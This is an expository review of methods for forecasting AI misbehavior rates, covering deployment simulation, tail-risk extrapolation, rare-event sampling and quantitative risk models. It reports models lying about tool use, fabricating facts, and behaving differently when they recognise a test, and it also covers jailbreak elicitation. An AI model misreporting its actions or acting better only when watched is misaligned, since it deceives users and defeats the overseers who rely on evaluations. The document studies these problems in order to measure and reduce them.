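One rival method used OpenAI's existing set of challenging prompts, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Across three releases and the nine categories that both methods cover, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and the challenging prompts 7 (54%). Of all 27 changes, including small ones, the simulation predicted 20 correctly and the challenging prompts 16.

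Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism. All four models scored 100% in that category, so the prompts predicted no change at each release, but the real rate went from 0.1 per 100,000 responses to 2.0, then to 0.8, then to 4.6. Without extremism, the simulation is right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7, a much smaller lead. Excluding extremism favors the challenging prompts too much, though, because a test that stays at zero while the real rate changes has failed to predict those changes. The challenging prompts also predicted the wrong direction in some cases. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, unsafe responses to challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. The simulation forecast a fall from 26.1 to 14.3.

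Forecasts of the rates were decent on average. Across the three releases, their correlation with the real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, though a high correlation is fairly easy to get when some behaviors are hundreds of times as common as others. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

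The simulation also had to compete with the assumption that nothing would change, which uses the previous model's real rate as the forecast for the new one. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate *p* against what happened, where *N* is the number of responses sampled after release and *K* is the number that the grader flagged:

loss = −[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower loss means the forecast made the outcome less surprising. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher than that of the naive forecast (p = 0.66). This result did not support the study's main registered hypothesis, that simulation beats the previous rate. Against rates derived from the challenging prompts, the simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues do not count this as confirmation,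 because they corrected the inputs after seeing the outcomes.

Three behaviors largely decided the comparison with the previous rate, because the loss depends mostly on common behaviors and large misses. The figures are per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
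| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly offset its failure on fabricated facts, and its error on calculator hacking made it less accurate overall than assuming no change. In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation's forecast for this behavior was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

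The simulation did better when rates changed more. Where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the naive forecast in 8 of 11 cases, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. Developers care most about large changes, but they can't tell beforehand which categories will have them, so they can't choose to trust the simulation only there. For now, it is reasonable to treat a large predicted rise as a reason to investigate and to give very little weight to a small predicted difference.

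The evidence that the audit can find unlisted misbehavior is encouraging but limited to one case. Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, was the only significant new misbehavior that the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period. A retrospective run showed that the audit would have found it before release, but the behavior was fairly common and the team already knew about it.

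### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users send the new model different messages than they sent its predecessor. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment as well as from GPT-5.2's. Comparing the replays of GPT-5.4 conversations with its real responses isolates the error from the simulated setting, because the conversation prefixes come from the same traffic. Comparing the two sets of replays isolates the effect of the change in messages.

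The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulation and the real product. If the simulation had matched the product perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was a difference in the software used to generate responses, which it says it has since fixed. This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

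Agents make the setting much harder to imitate. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls to tools that read and change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Instead, the team had a second model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce, once the tool simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. In later tests on GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one about 42% of the time.

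OpenAI now compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both tend to cancel. For GPT-5.6 Sol, this produced a forecast that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and OpenAI judged that the model still met its safety bar. The same system card shows that forecasts cannot always be checked. OpenAI had changed its simulation so much since GPT-5.5, the next model after the one in the main test, that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened. To check a forecast, a developer must keep measuring in the same way for long enough, which OpenAI says it will make a priority.

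Outsiders also need conversations to replay, and OpenAI's are private. The team therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 by people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing them. Estimates from replaying 100,000 of these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. For the misconduct categories, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. An outside auditor could replay public chats to spot big differences between models, but would struggle to verify a developer's published rate.

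### When a model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. To measure it, Williams and colleagues started a fresh session with GPT-5.2, showed it complete records of its own earlier work, and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The signs of a test were mostly in the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

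Recognizing a test when asked is easier than noticing one unprompted, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for signs that it had noticed. The model reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of its responses to such tests, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. It reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of its responses to alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real traffic.

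This is a bigger problem for a rate than for an ability. In a capability test, evaluators ask the model to do its best at a stated task, and a model that knows it is in a test has still received that request. Recognition spoils the result mainly if the model underperforms on purpose. A rate is supposed to describe what the model does when it believes the stakes are real, so merely noticing the test can change the answer. Let *a* be the share of test responses in which the model believes it is in a test. Then:

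measured rate = *a* × (rate when it believes this) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves 1% of the time normally and 0.1% of the time when it believes it is in a test. If it notices 99% of tests, the measured rate is 0.11%, about a ninth of the normal rate. If it notices 5%, the measured rate is 0.96%. The measured rate can also be too high, if a model behaves carelessly because it thinks nothing is real. Models sometimes take real users for testers too, so an accurate simulation needs to produce about as much suspicion as real use does, as one did for GPT-5.2.

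The contrast with traditional tests is a somewhat unfair basis for judging hard prompts in general. The comparison included coding benchmarks, a mathematics competition and artificial scenarios designed to tempt a model into misconduct, but not the challenging prompts. OpenAI also says that many of its traditional evaluations come from real traffic and don't have this problem.

Newer models may also be better at noticing simulations. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of cases and in GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol (34 against 73), possibly because it behaved better when it recognized a test. That explanation is less likely because Astra still had about 57% fewer flags in the tasks where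 neither model showed signs of awareness. It can't be ruled out, though, because a model can notice a test without writing so in its reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes there than its predecessor.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, was more cautious about its own artificial tests of deception and sabotage. Astra's responses expressed awareness of being tested 41.1% of the time at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because of this and the three-day testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in these tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

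### What past traffic leaves out

Williams and colleagues acknowledge the method's main limit, which is that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it even once is about 10%, but it would occur about 100 times in a billion real conversations. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could practically detect in its experiments at one in 200,000 messages. The search for new kinds of misbehavior after GPT-5.4's release was less sensitive. It covered about 700,000 conversations and relied on the assumption that the audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times, so finding nothing ruled out only behaviors more common than about one in 35,000. Sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it can make rarer failures detectable, but only if some past conversation would trigger them.

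Past conversations also reflect what people asked of the previous model. If a new model can work unattended for a day or use a new tool, people will give it jobs that no one gave its predecessor, and the replay won't include those jobs. Williams and colleagues tested only models within one series, and they warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

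In a replay, the new model writes a single response to a conversation that its predecessor conducted, so the replay can't show where the new model would have led the user over 50 exchanges. One would expect this to hide harms such as emotional reliance, for which the simulation forecast 10.6 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4 when the real rate was 32.1. The single-response limit may explain that underestimate, but this is a guess, and simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

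Determined attackers are the most serious omission for catastrophic risk. They are rare, and careful ones would probably either refuse to let OpenAI use their data or work through the API, which the ChatGPT study excluded. Even if one of their conversations entered the sample, the replay would present the new model with an attack tuned to the old one. The new model might refuse that attack, and the simulation would record a safe response even if a reworded version would have worked.

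## The case for joining both in one risk estimate

Suppose an evaluator knew the elicitation probability of every query a model will receive, meaning the chance that one response to it shows the bad behavior, and sorted the queries from highest to lowest. The average over the whole list would be the behavior rate. The top of the list would be what an attacker is looking for. People who want a single risk estimate start from this picture. For them "can it" and "how often" are two readings of one distribution, and a good enough estimate of the distribution would answer both. (A capability test also varies the model's tools and training, so strictly speaking there is one such list for each setup.)

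Heavy use also narrows the difference between whether a model can give a bad response and whether it will, since with enough queries even a tiny rate makes at least one bad response nearly certain. But a test of a thousand queries will almost never include the one-in-a-million query that does the most damage.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed a way to estimate the highest elicitation probabilities from a small sample. For a deployment of *n* queries, they forecast the worst-query risk (the largest elicitation probability among those queries), the behavior frequency (the share of queries with elicitation probabilities above a cutoff), and the aggregate risk (the chance of at least one bad response).

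All three depend mainly on the tail of the distribution. Let *Q(n)* be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches, so that *Q(100)* marks off the top 1%. The forecast of the worst-query risk is *Q(n)* itself. For the behavior frequency, one finds the *n* at which *Q(n)* equals the cutoff and takes 1/*n*. For the aggregate risk, one simulates a deployment, drawing most queries from the measured distribution and the rarest from the forecast. The forecast takes four steps:

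1. Estimate *p*, the elicitation probability, for each query in the test set.
2. Convert each *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). The score rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share against the score.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability.

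Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. One of them, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this plot, and the paper gives reasons to expect it here.

The line has a simple meaning for the probabilities themselves. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −ln *p* for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion. Suppose that the top 1-in-100 query has a *p* of 0.0001 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a *p* of 0.001. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.21 to 6.91, or by a quarter, and the forecast continues at that pace:

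| Query | −ln *p* | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | 2.1% |
| Top 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.91 | 5.4% |

Suppose also that the bottom 99% of queries never produce the behavior. A tester who tried 1,000 queries once each would have only about a 0.5% chance of seeing a bad response. In a deployment of a million queries, the worst query would produce the behavior about 5% of the time, users would get about five bad responses, and the aggregate risk would be above 99%. The ten worst queries would account for only about 6% of those bad responses. A developer who found and fixed all ten would leave the behavior rate almost unchanged, but would make the behavior noticeably harder to elicit for an attacker who knew those queries.

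The extrapolation is sensitive to small errors in the measured *p*. If the top 1-in-1,000 query had a *p* of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast for a million queries would be 1.4%, and with a *p* of 0.002 it would be 15%. Fitting ten points reduces some of this noise, but the paper acknowledges that its forecasts depend on which queries happen to be in the test set.

### How accurate the forecasts were

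For the main test, Jones and colleagues simulated people asking for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. For each of four models, the researchers forecast the worst-query risk from a small part of the queries and compared it with the risk they measured in a much larger part. As a baseline, they used a log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest ones, and estimates the extremes from that curve.

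Of the misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of test and deployment sizes, the figure was 72%. The new method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. This matters because a developer who underestimates the risk may release a model that it should have held back.

The average error over the same wider range was less encouraging, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50 (the log-normal method's was about 250). If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than a factor of ten, the others must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The average absolute error was below 0.02, so many of these misses probably concern probabilities too small for the error to matter in practice. Still, the method seems to be usually fairly accurate but occasionally far off, and a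 developer can't tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

In most of these tests, the researchers also took a shortcut. They calculated the probability that a model would write one particular sentence, which takes a single pass through the model, instead of checking whether it gave useful instructions. Real instructions can take many forms. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 responses to each query and looked for a telltale keyword anywhere in the text. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of about 1.5, and the forecast correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would work more than half the time. This is better evidence for the method, though a response can contain the keyword without giving usable instructions.

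The forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Real attackers would adapt to the model's refusals, but the simulated ones did not. The deployments were at most about three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue that far, but nobody has checked a forecast across the six orders of magnitude from a thousand queries to a billion. The models also date from 2024.

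### Measuring rare behavior with fewer samples

A forecast of this kind needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating small probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many responses. If *p* is 0.0001, an evaluator needs 10,000 responses on average to see the behavior once. Sampling this many responses can reveal much more harmful behavior. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both answered harmfully 1.6% of the time. After 10,000 tries per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

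Their remedy is importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse, and sample responses from that version. They weight each harmful response by the probability that the original model would write it divided by the probability that the unsafe version would. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write a response, that response gets a weight of 0.001. Harmless responses get a weight of zero, and the average weight across all responses estimates the original model's *p*. These estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 0.0001.

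The same study shows that an evaluator can learn little from one query. Another model reworded each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, and the rewordings often changed *p* by several orders of magnitude. For one request to the model Phi-4, *p* went from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to forecast the worst-query risk in the other 70%, with good results. However, this was an easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and the random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both.

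Their method requires access to a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most leading systems. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of an unsafe version, and repeatedly shift sampling toward partial responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates of *p* as inputs to the forecasts described above.

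A probability alone doesn't show how bad the behavior is when it happens. To judge that, an evaluator also needs examples of the behavior, in the proportions the model would produce them. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested how well current methods can supply such examples. They sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 real user prompts from a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and checked the resulting billion responses for simple features such as profanity or a switch of language. They made 21 tasks from these, with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10, and compared each method's examples with those found by sampling.

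No method produced representative examples with little computation. Writing special prompts or steering the model's activations took little computation, but the examples remained unrepresentative even with more. Training the model on true examples worked better, but someone first has to find those examples by sampling, which the methods are meant to avoid. The result doesn't refute Angell and colleagues, who need only a probability and can use weights to correct for an unrepresentative sampler. But the correction becomes unreliable if the sampler almost never produces some common form of the behavior. If methods fail on swear words in 50-token answers from a tiny model, it is hard to be confident that they will work on an agent that sabotages a codebase over several hours.

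### From a bad response to expected harm

Even a perfect forecast of bad responses would not be a risk estimate, because someone has to ask for help and then succeed in using it. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as how often someone sets off a harmful sequence of events, times the chance that the sequence runs to the end, times the harm that results. For deliberate misuse, it helps to split the middle term into the model's willingness and its ability:

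expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance the model goes along × added chance of success × harm per success

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it. The "added" chance of success measures the model's uplift.

In a hypothetical case, ten groups a year try to make a weapon, the model helps 5% of them, its help raises their chance of success by two percentage points, and each success kills 10,000 people. The model's help then adds an average of one success per century, or 100 expected deaths a year.

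If the model's help adds nothing, the product is zero, and the number of groups and the quality of the refusals don't matter. The earlier argument for testing ability first therefore still holds in the combined estimate. The other factors are rarely zero, since a developer can't eliminate all would-be attackers and no refusal training has proved perfect. But the product is zero only if the model is certain to lack the ability. Murray and colleagues quote a formula by Wisakanto and colleagues that starts with the probability that the capability exists. If the tests leave a 5% chance that the model has the ability, expected deaths fall from 100 a year to five.

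Once a developer concedes that its model has the ability, it has to use the other terms in the formula to show that the risk is low. Suppose it seeks the same twentyfold reduction through better refusals and cuts the model's chance of complying with a request from 5% to 0.25%. That would be enough if every group made only one request. But a group that makes 100 independent requests and needs only one answer would get it 99.4% of the time before the improvement and 22% of the time after, so the risk falls by a factor of only 4.5.

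The chance that the model complies therefore differs between ordinary users and attackers, and evaluators can't take it from a traffic study alone. Deployment simulation can estimate it fairly directly for ordinary users. An attacker's chance depends on how many queries they try and how good those queries are, so the relevant figure is closer to the worst-query risk. A combined estimate needs both figures, each applied to its own group.

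The formula also covers a kind of danger that capability thresholds tend to miss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways a model can help attackers: it can make their attacks succeed more often, let them launch more attacks, or let them go after larger and better-defended victims. If a model let criminals launch ten times as many attacks without making any single attack better, the expected damage would be ten times as high. A test of whether the model can break into a hardened target would not detect that increase.

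Murray and colleagues first estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how much each factor would change if a model reached a given score on a benchmark, and collect a most likely value and a confidence interval for each. A simulation draws from these ranges many times to produce a distribution of outcomes, which is used to calculate figures such as the probability that annual cyber damage exceeds a certain sum. One advantage over verbal judgments is that real events can show the estimate to be wrong, for example if the risk model predicts ten times the usual damage and damage does not change.

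### Modeling a tendency

The chance that a model goes along is a tendency, and a measured rate strictly applies only to the kind of inputs that evaluators sampled. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues want to measure the tendency itself and use it to predict behavior on new tasks. They start from item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The usual curve for an ability is:

P(success) = σ(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

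Here *θ* is the ability of the person or model, *b* is the difficulty of the task, and *a* sets how sharply the chance of success rises around that difficulty. More ability never hurts. A tendency is different, because a model can have too much of it as well as too little. They therefore give each task an ideal band, from a lower edge *l* to an upper edge *u*, and multiply two curves:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(*θ* − *l*)) × σ(*a*(*u* − *θ*))

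The constant *A* sets the chance of success to 1 in the middle of the band. The paper makes the sides of narrow bands steeper so that the chance at each edge stays near one half.

One of the paper's examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. On the paper's scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With the parameter *a* set to 1, a model at −1 would choose correctly every time, a model at 1 about 54% of the time, and a model at 3 only 4% of the time.

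If the upper edge moves to infinity, the second curve becomes 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the ability curve. In this framework, an ability is therefore the special case of a trait that a system can't have too much of. That would let evaluators combine abilities and tendencies in one prediction. For an AI agent, the relevant trait might be its readiness to act without permission. An agent with too little of it never finishes the job, while one with too much deletes files it should have left alone.

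The evidence so far is promising but narrow. The researchers used prompts to push six families of models toward either end of four traits, including risk aversion and the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. Traits estimated on one benchmark predicted behavior on other tasks, and using both abilities and tendencies gave better predictions than using either alone. The follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, attributes the gain to the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, on question sets such as TimeQA. That habit would be expected to matter there, because the text provided doesn't contain the answer to half the questions.

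The follow-up extends the method to 28 traits, including the need for power and Machiavellianism, but the scale is still rough. One AI model wrote each test item with an intended band of levels, and another judged the band without seeing the first model's answer. Of 8,374 items, they agreed exactly on 30.5% and came within one level at both edges on 83.2%, though the scale has only seven levels. Every intended band also extends to one end of the scale, so no single item tests for both too much and too little of a trait.

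Catastrophic misuse poses a more basic problem, since attackers write their own instructions. The experiment worked because prompts could shift the traits, so *θ* describes a model together with its instructions. A trait that evaluators measured under the default prompt may predict what happens to ordinary users quite well but be a poor guide to what happens when an attacker uses the model.

### When the factors depend on one another

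Multiplying the factors is correct as long as each one is conditional on the steps before it. In practice, the factors come from separate studies, and their product can then be badly wrong. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled. Skilled attackers get past the safeguards 50% of the time and then succeed 20% of the time. The others get past 1% of the time and then succeed 0.1% of the time.

- On average, 5.9% of attackers get past the safeguards.
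- If all of them got the model's help, 2.1% would succeed.
- Multiplying these averages gives a success rate of 0.12%.
- The true success rate is 1.0%, about eight times as high.

A jailbreak study might accurately estimate how often attempts get past a model's safeguards, and a laboratory trial could accurately estimate how often people succeed with the model's answer if its participants had the same mix of skills as real attackers. Multiplying the two averages would still be misleading, because the people who get past the safeguards are mostly the people who know what to do with the answer. The number of attempts also depends on what the model can do. If word spreads that a model can build working exploits, more people will try to use it for that.

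Bayesian networks are a standard tool for this problem. They represent each factor as a node and specify how its probabilities depend on the values of the others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see this as the networks' main advantage over simpler models that treat the factors as independent. But a network needs a probability for every combination of linked conditions, and experts find it hard to give well-calibrated ones. The paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on which available method is best, even though the European Union's code of practice calls for developers to use the best one.

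### A number that is mostly judgment

The number of attempts has the weakest evidence of all the factors. Laboratories can measure what a model knows and how often it refuses, but nobody can run an experiment on how many people want to release a pathogen. Murray and colleagues point out that the rarity of past biological attacks puts an upper limit on the frequency, but that rarity reflects a time when such attacks were harder. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable.

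If each of the four factors could be ten times too high or too low, and the errors are independent, the product could be off by a factor of about 100 in either direction. The 100 expected deaths a year in the earlier example could then be anywhere from one to 10,000. A developer can't use a range that wide to decide whether to release a model, and reporting only the middle of it would be misleading.

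Readers of a single number also can't tell which parts of it were measured and which were guessed. A developer can halve its estimated risk by spending months on better safeguards or simply by assuming half as many attackers, and the headline figure is the same either way. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies would have an incentive to produce artificially low estimates if a release depended on them. They suggest, among other remedies, breaking a scenario into steps and giving each to a different assessor, so that no single assessor can easily steer the total. This probably helps against manipulation, but it makes the dependence problem worse, because an assessor who sees only one step doesn't know what kind of attacker has reached it.

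Supporters of risk estimates can fairly reply that a company releasing a model accepts some level of risk and relies on a guess about it, even if it never writes that guess down. Koessler and colleagues also note that a threshold based only on whether harm is possible can be too strict, because other obstacles may prevent the harm.

### Using risk estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds for different purposes. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In the United States, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from continuing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits better in principle than capability thresholds but much harder to evaluate. They therefore recommend that companies decide how much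 risk is acceptable, use risk models to find the capability level at which an AI model would exceed it, and then rely mainly on tests for that capability. They recommend that risk estimates inform these decisions without determining them.

Suppose society would accept ten expected deaths a year from this scenario. By the earlier formula, with ten attempts a year, a 5% chance that the model complies, and 10,000 deaths per success, the model may raise the chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points. Evaluators can then look for a test that would detect an effect of that size. The limit still depends on a guess about attackers, since it would be 0.02 points with 100 attempts a year and 2 points with one. But people make that guess before they know how a particular model has scored, when they have less reason to bias it, and outsiders can dispute it separately from the test results.

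The division of labor also suits each tool's strengths. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks for thresholds specific enough that evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. Two teams could plausibly agree that a model solved 60% of a set of laboratory problems, but probably not on how many deaths to expect from it.

The proposal works best while models are below the thresholds. Once a model has crossed one, as OpenAI concluded that Astra had in cybersecurity, further tests of the same ability no longer show whether a release is safe. The decision then depends on how well the safeguards hold, who attacks them and how often, so the developer has to rely most on risk estimates when their least reliable factors matter most.

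## Which inputs to test, and how many

Evaluators who can collect 10,000 responses from a model should divide them among inputs according to what they want to measure. To estimate a behavior rate, they should draw many inputs in the proportions in which users send them, and one response to each is often enough. To test for a capability, they should choose a few hard tasks that match steps in the threat model and run the model many times on each.

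Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, provides the statistics behind the advice on rates. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of questions. With *n* inputs and *K* responses to each, the variance of the average score is:

variance = *V*/*n* + *W*/(*nK*)

*V* measures how much the expected score varies between inputs, and *W* measures how much the score of a single response varies by chance. If the total number of responses, *nK*, is fixed, adding inputs shrinks the *V* term and leaves the *W* term unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, *V* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. Ten thousand inputs with one response each give a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5 percentage points. A thousand inputs with ten responses each require the same number of responses but give a standard error of 1.0 point.

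A capability test is different because the evaluators care about particular tasks. If a model can do one dangerous task 5% of the time, a single attempt will miss the ability 95% of the time, however many other tasks are in the test. A hundred attempts at that task would have a 99.4% chance of revealing the ability.

Evaluators who draw inputs "as users send them" still have to choose how to weight users and which weeks to sample. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly, so a person who sends 1,000 messages has 1,000 times the weight of a person who sends one. This works for counting bad responses but not for finding the share of users who ever receive one. In the typical category they tracked, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A very large sample from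 two weeks of traffic can therefore give a precise rate for that period but still be a poor estimate of the rate over the next two weeks.

### Averages that answer neither question

Many test sets contain whatever prompts the evaluators could write or collect, and the average over such a set depends on the mix. Suppose a model mishandles 10% of hostile prompts and 0.01% of ordinary ones:

| Share of hostile prompts | Average failure rate |
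|---|---|
| Half (a test set) | 5% |
| A tenth (another test set) | 1% |
| One in 1,000 (real traffic) | 0.02% |

Neither test set gives the rate that users experience. The average over either set also doesn't measure the risk from attackers, who send only hostile prompts and keep using the ones that work.

Averaging over tasks causes a similar problem. Suppose one model always completes one task out of ten and never the others, while a second model completes each task 10% of the time. Both score 10%. With 50 attempts per task, the first model still completes only one task, but the second has a 99.5% chance of completing any given task at least once.

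METR, a research non-profit, tests how well AI agents work on their own. In an example protocol from 2024, it sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, averages the success rates within each level, and adds up the seven averages. It then converts a total of *L* to a "horizon" of 4 to the power *L* minutes. Each level has the same weight, so adding 50 easy tasks should not change a model's score.

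The horizon can still hide what matters for a given threat. One of METR's hypothetical agents fails 30% of the tasks that take a person several minutes, but still gets a horizon of 2.8 hours because it completes 20% of the month-long tasks. METR treats such a profile as a sign that the score is misleading. If the threat is a month-long attack that has to work only once, evaluators should look at the 20% success rate on month-long tasks.

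### What a clean test rules out

Evaluators often test a model many times and see no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance that *m* independent trials all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*m*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*) ≈ 3/*m*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were higher than 3/*m*, the chance of a clean result would have been less than 5%, so statisticians call 3/*m* the 95% upper bound.

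After a thousand clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At an illustrative volume of a billion responses a day, that would be 3 million bad ones. To show that a rate is below 1 in 10 million, evaluators need about 30 million clean trials. With no failures, the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. The 3 rises to 4.7 with one failure and 6.3 with two.

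A search for unknown kinds of misbehavior needs an even larger sample. By the formula, 700,000 clean conversations would rule out any failure more common than about 1 in 230,000. Williams and colleagues ran a search of that size but could rule out only failures more common than about 1 in 35,000, partly because their audit needed ten occurrences to detect a behavior. They also allowed for up to ten new behaviors, any of which they could miss by chance. To keep the chance of missing any of them at 5%, they needed an expected 20 occurrences of each behavior instead of 3.

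The bound 3/*m* can be far too pessimistic because it uses only the number of trials, and a developer usually knows more. If the last five models all failed about once in 100,000 responses, a similar sixth model is unlikely to fail 0.3% of the time, even though that is the bound from 1,000 clean trials. The tail extrapolation described earlier also gets more information from each prompt by measuring how close the model comes to failing. A developer can reasonably use either kind of evidence, but the first assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and the second assumes that the tail keeps its shape. The clean trials don't support these assumptions, so the developer should have to defend them separately in a release decision.

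Developers could also use deployment as the test. At a billion responses a day, users would generate 30 million in about 43 minutes, and a staged release with a good monitor could measure rates too low for any laboratory test to detect. This is sensible for insults and invented facts, but measuring a failure that could kill thousands of people this way would mean waiting for it to happen.

### Prompts that resemble one another

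The bound assumes independent trials, but test prompts are often related. Evaluators may write ten versions of one scenario, translate a question into ten languages, or ask several questions about the same passage. If the model handles one of these well, it will probably handle the others well, so each extra prompt adds less information than an unrelated one would.

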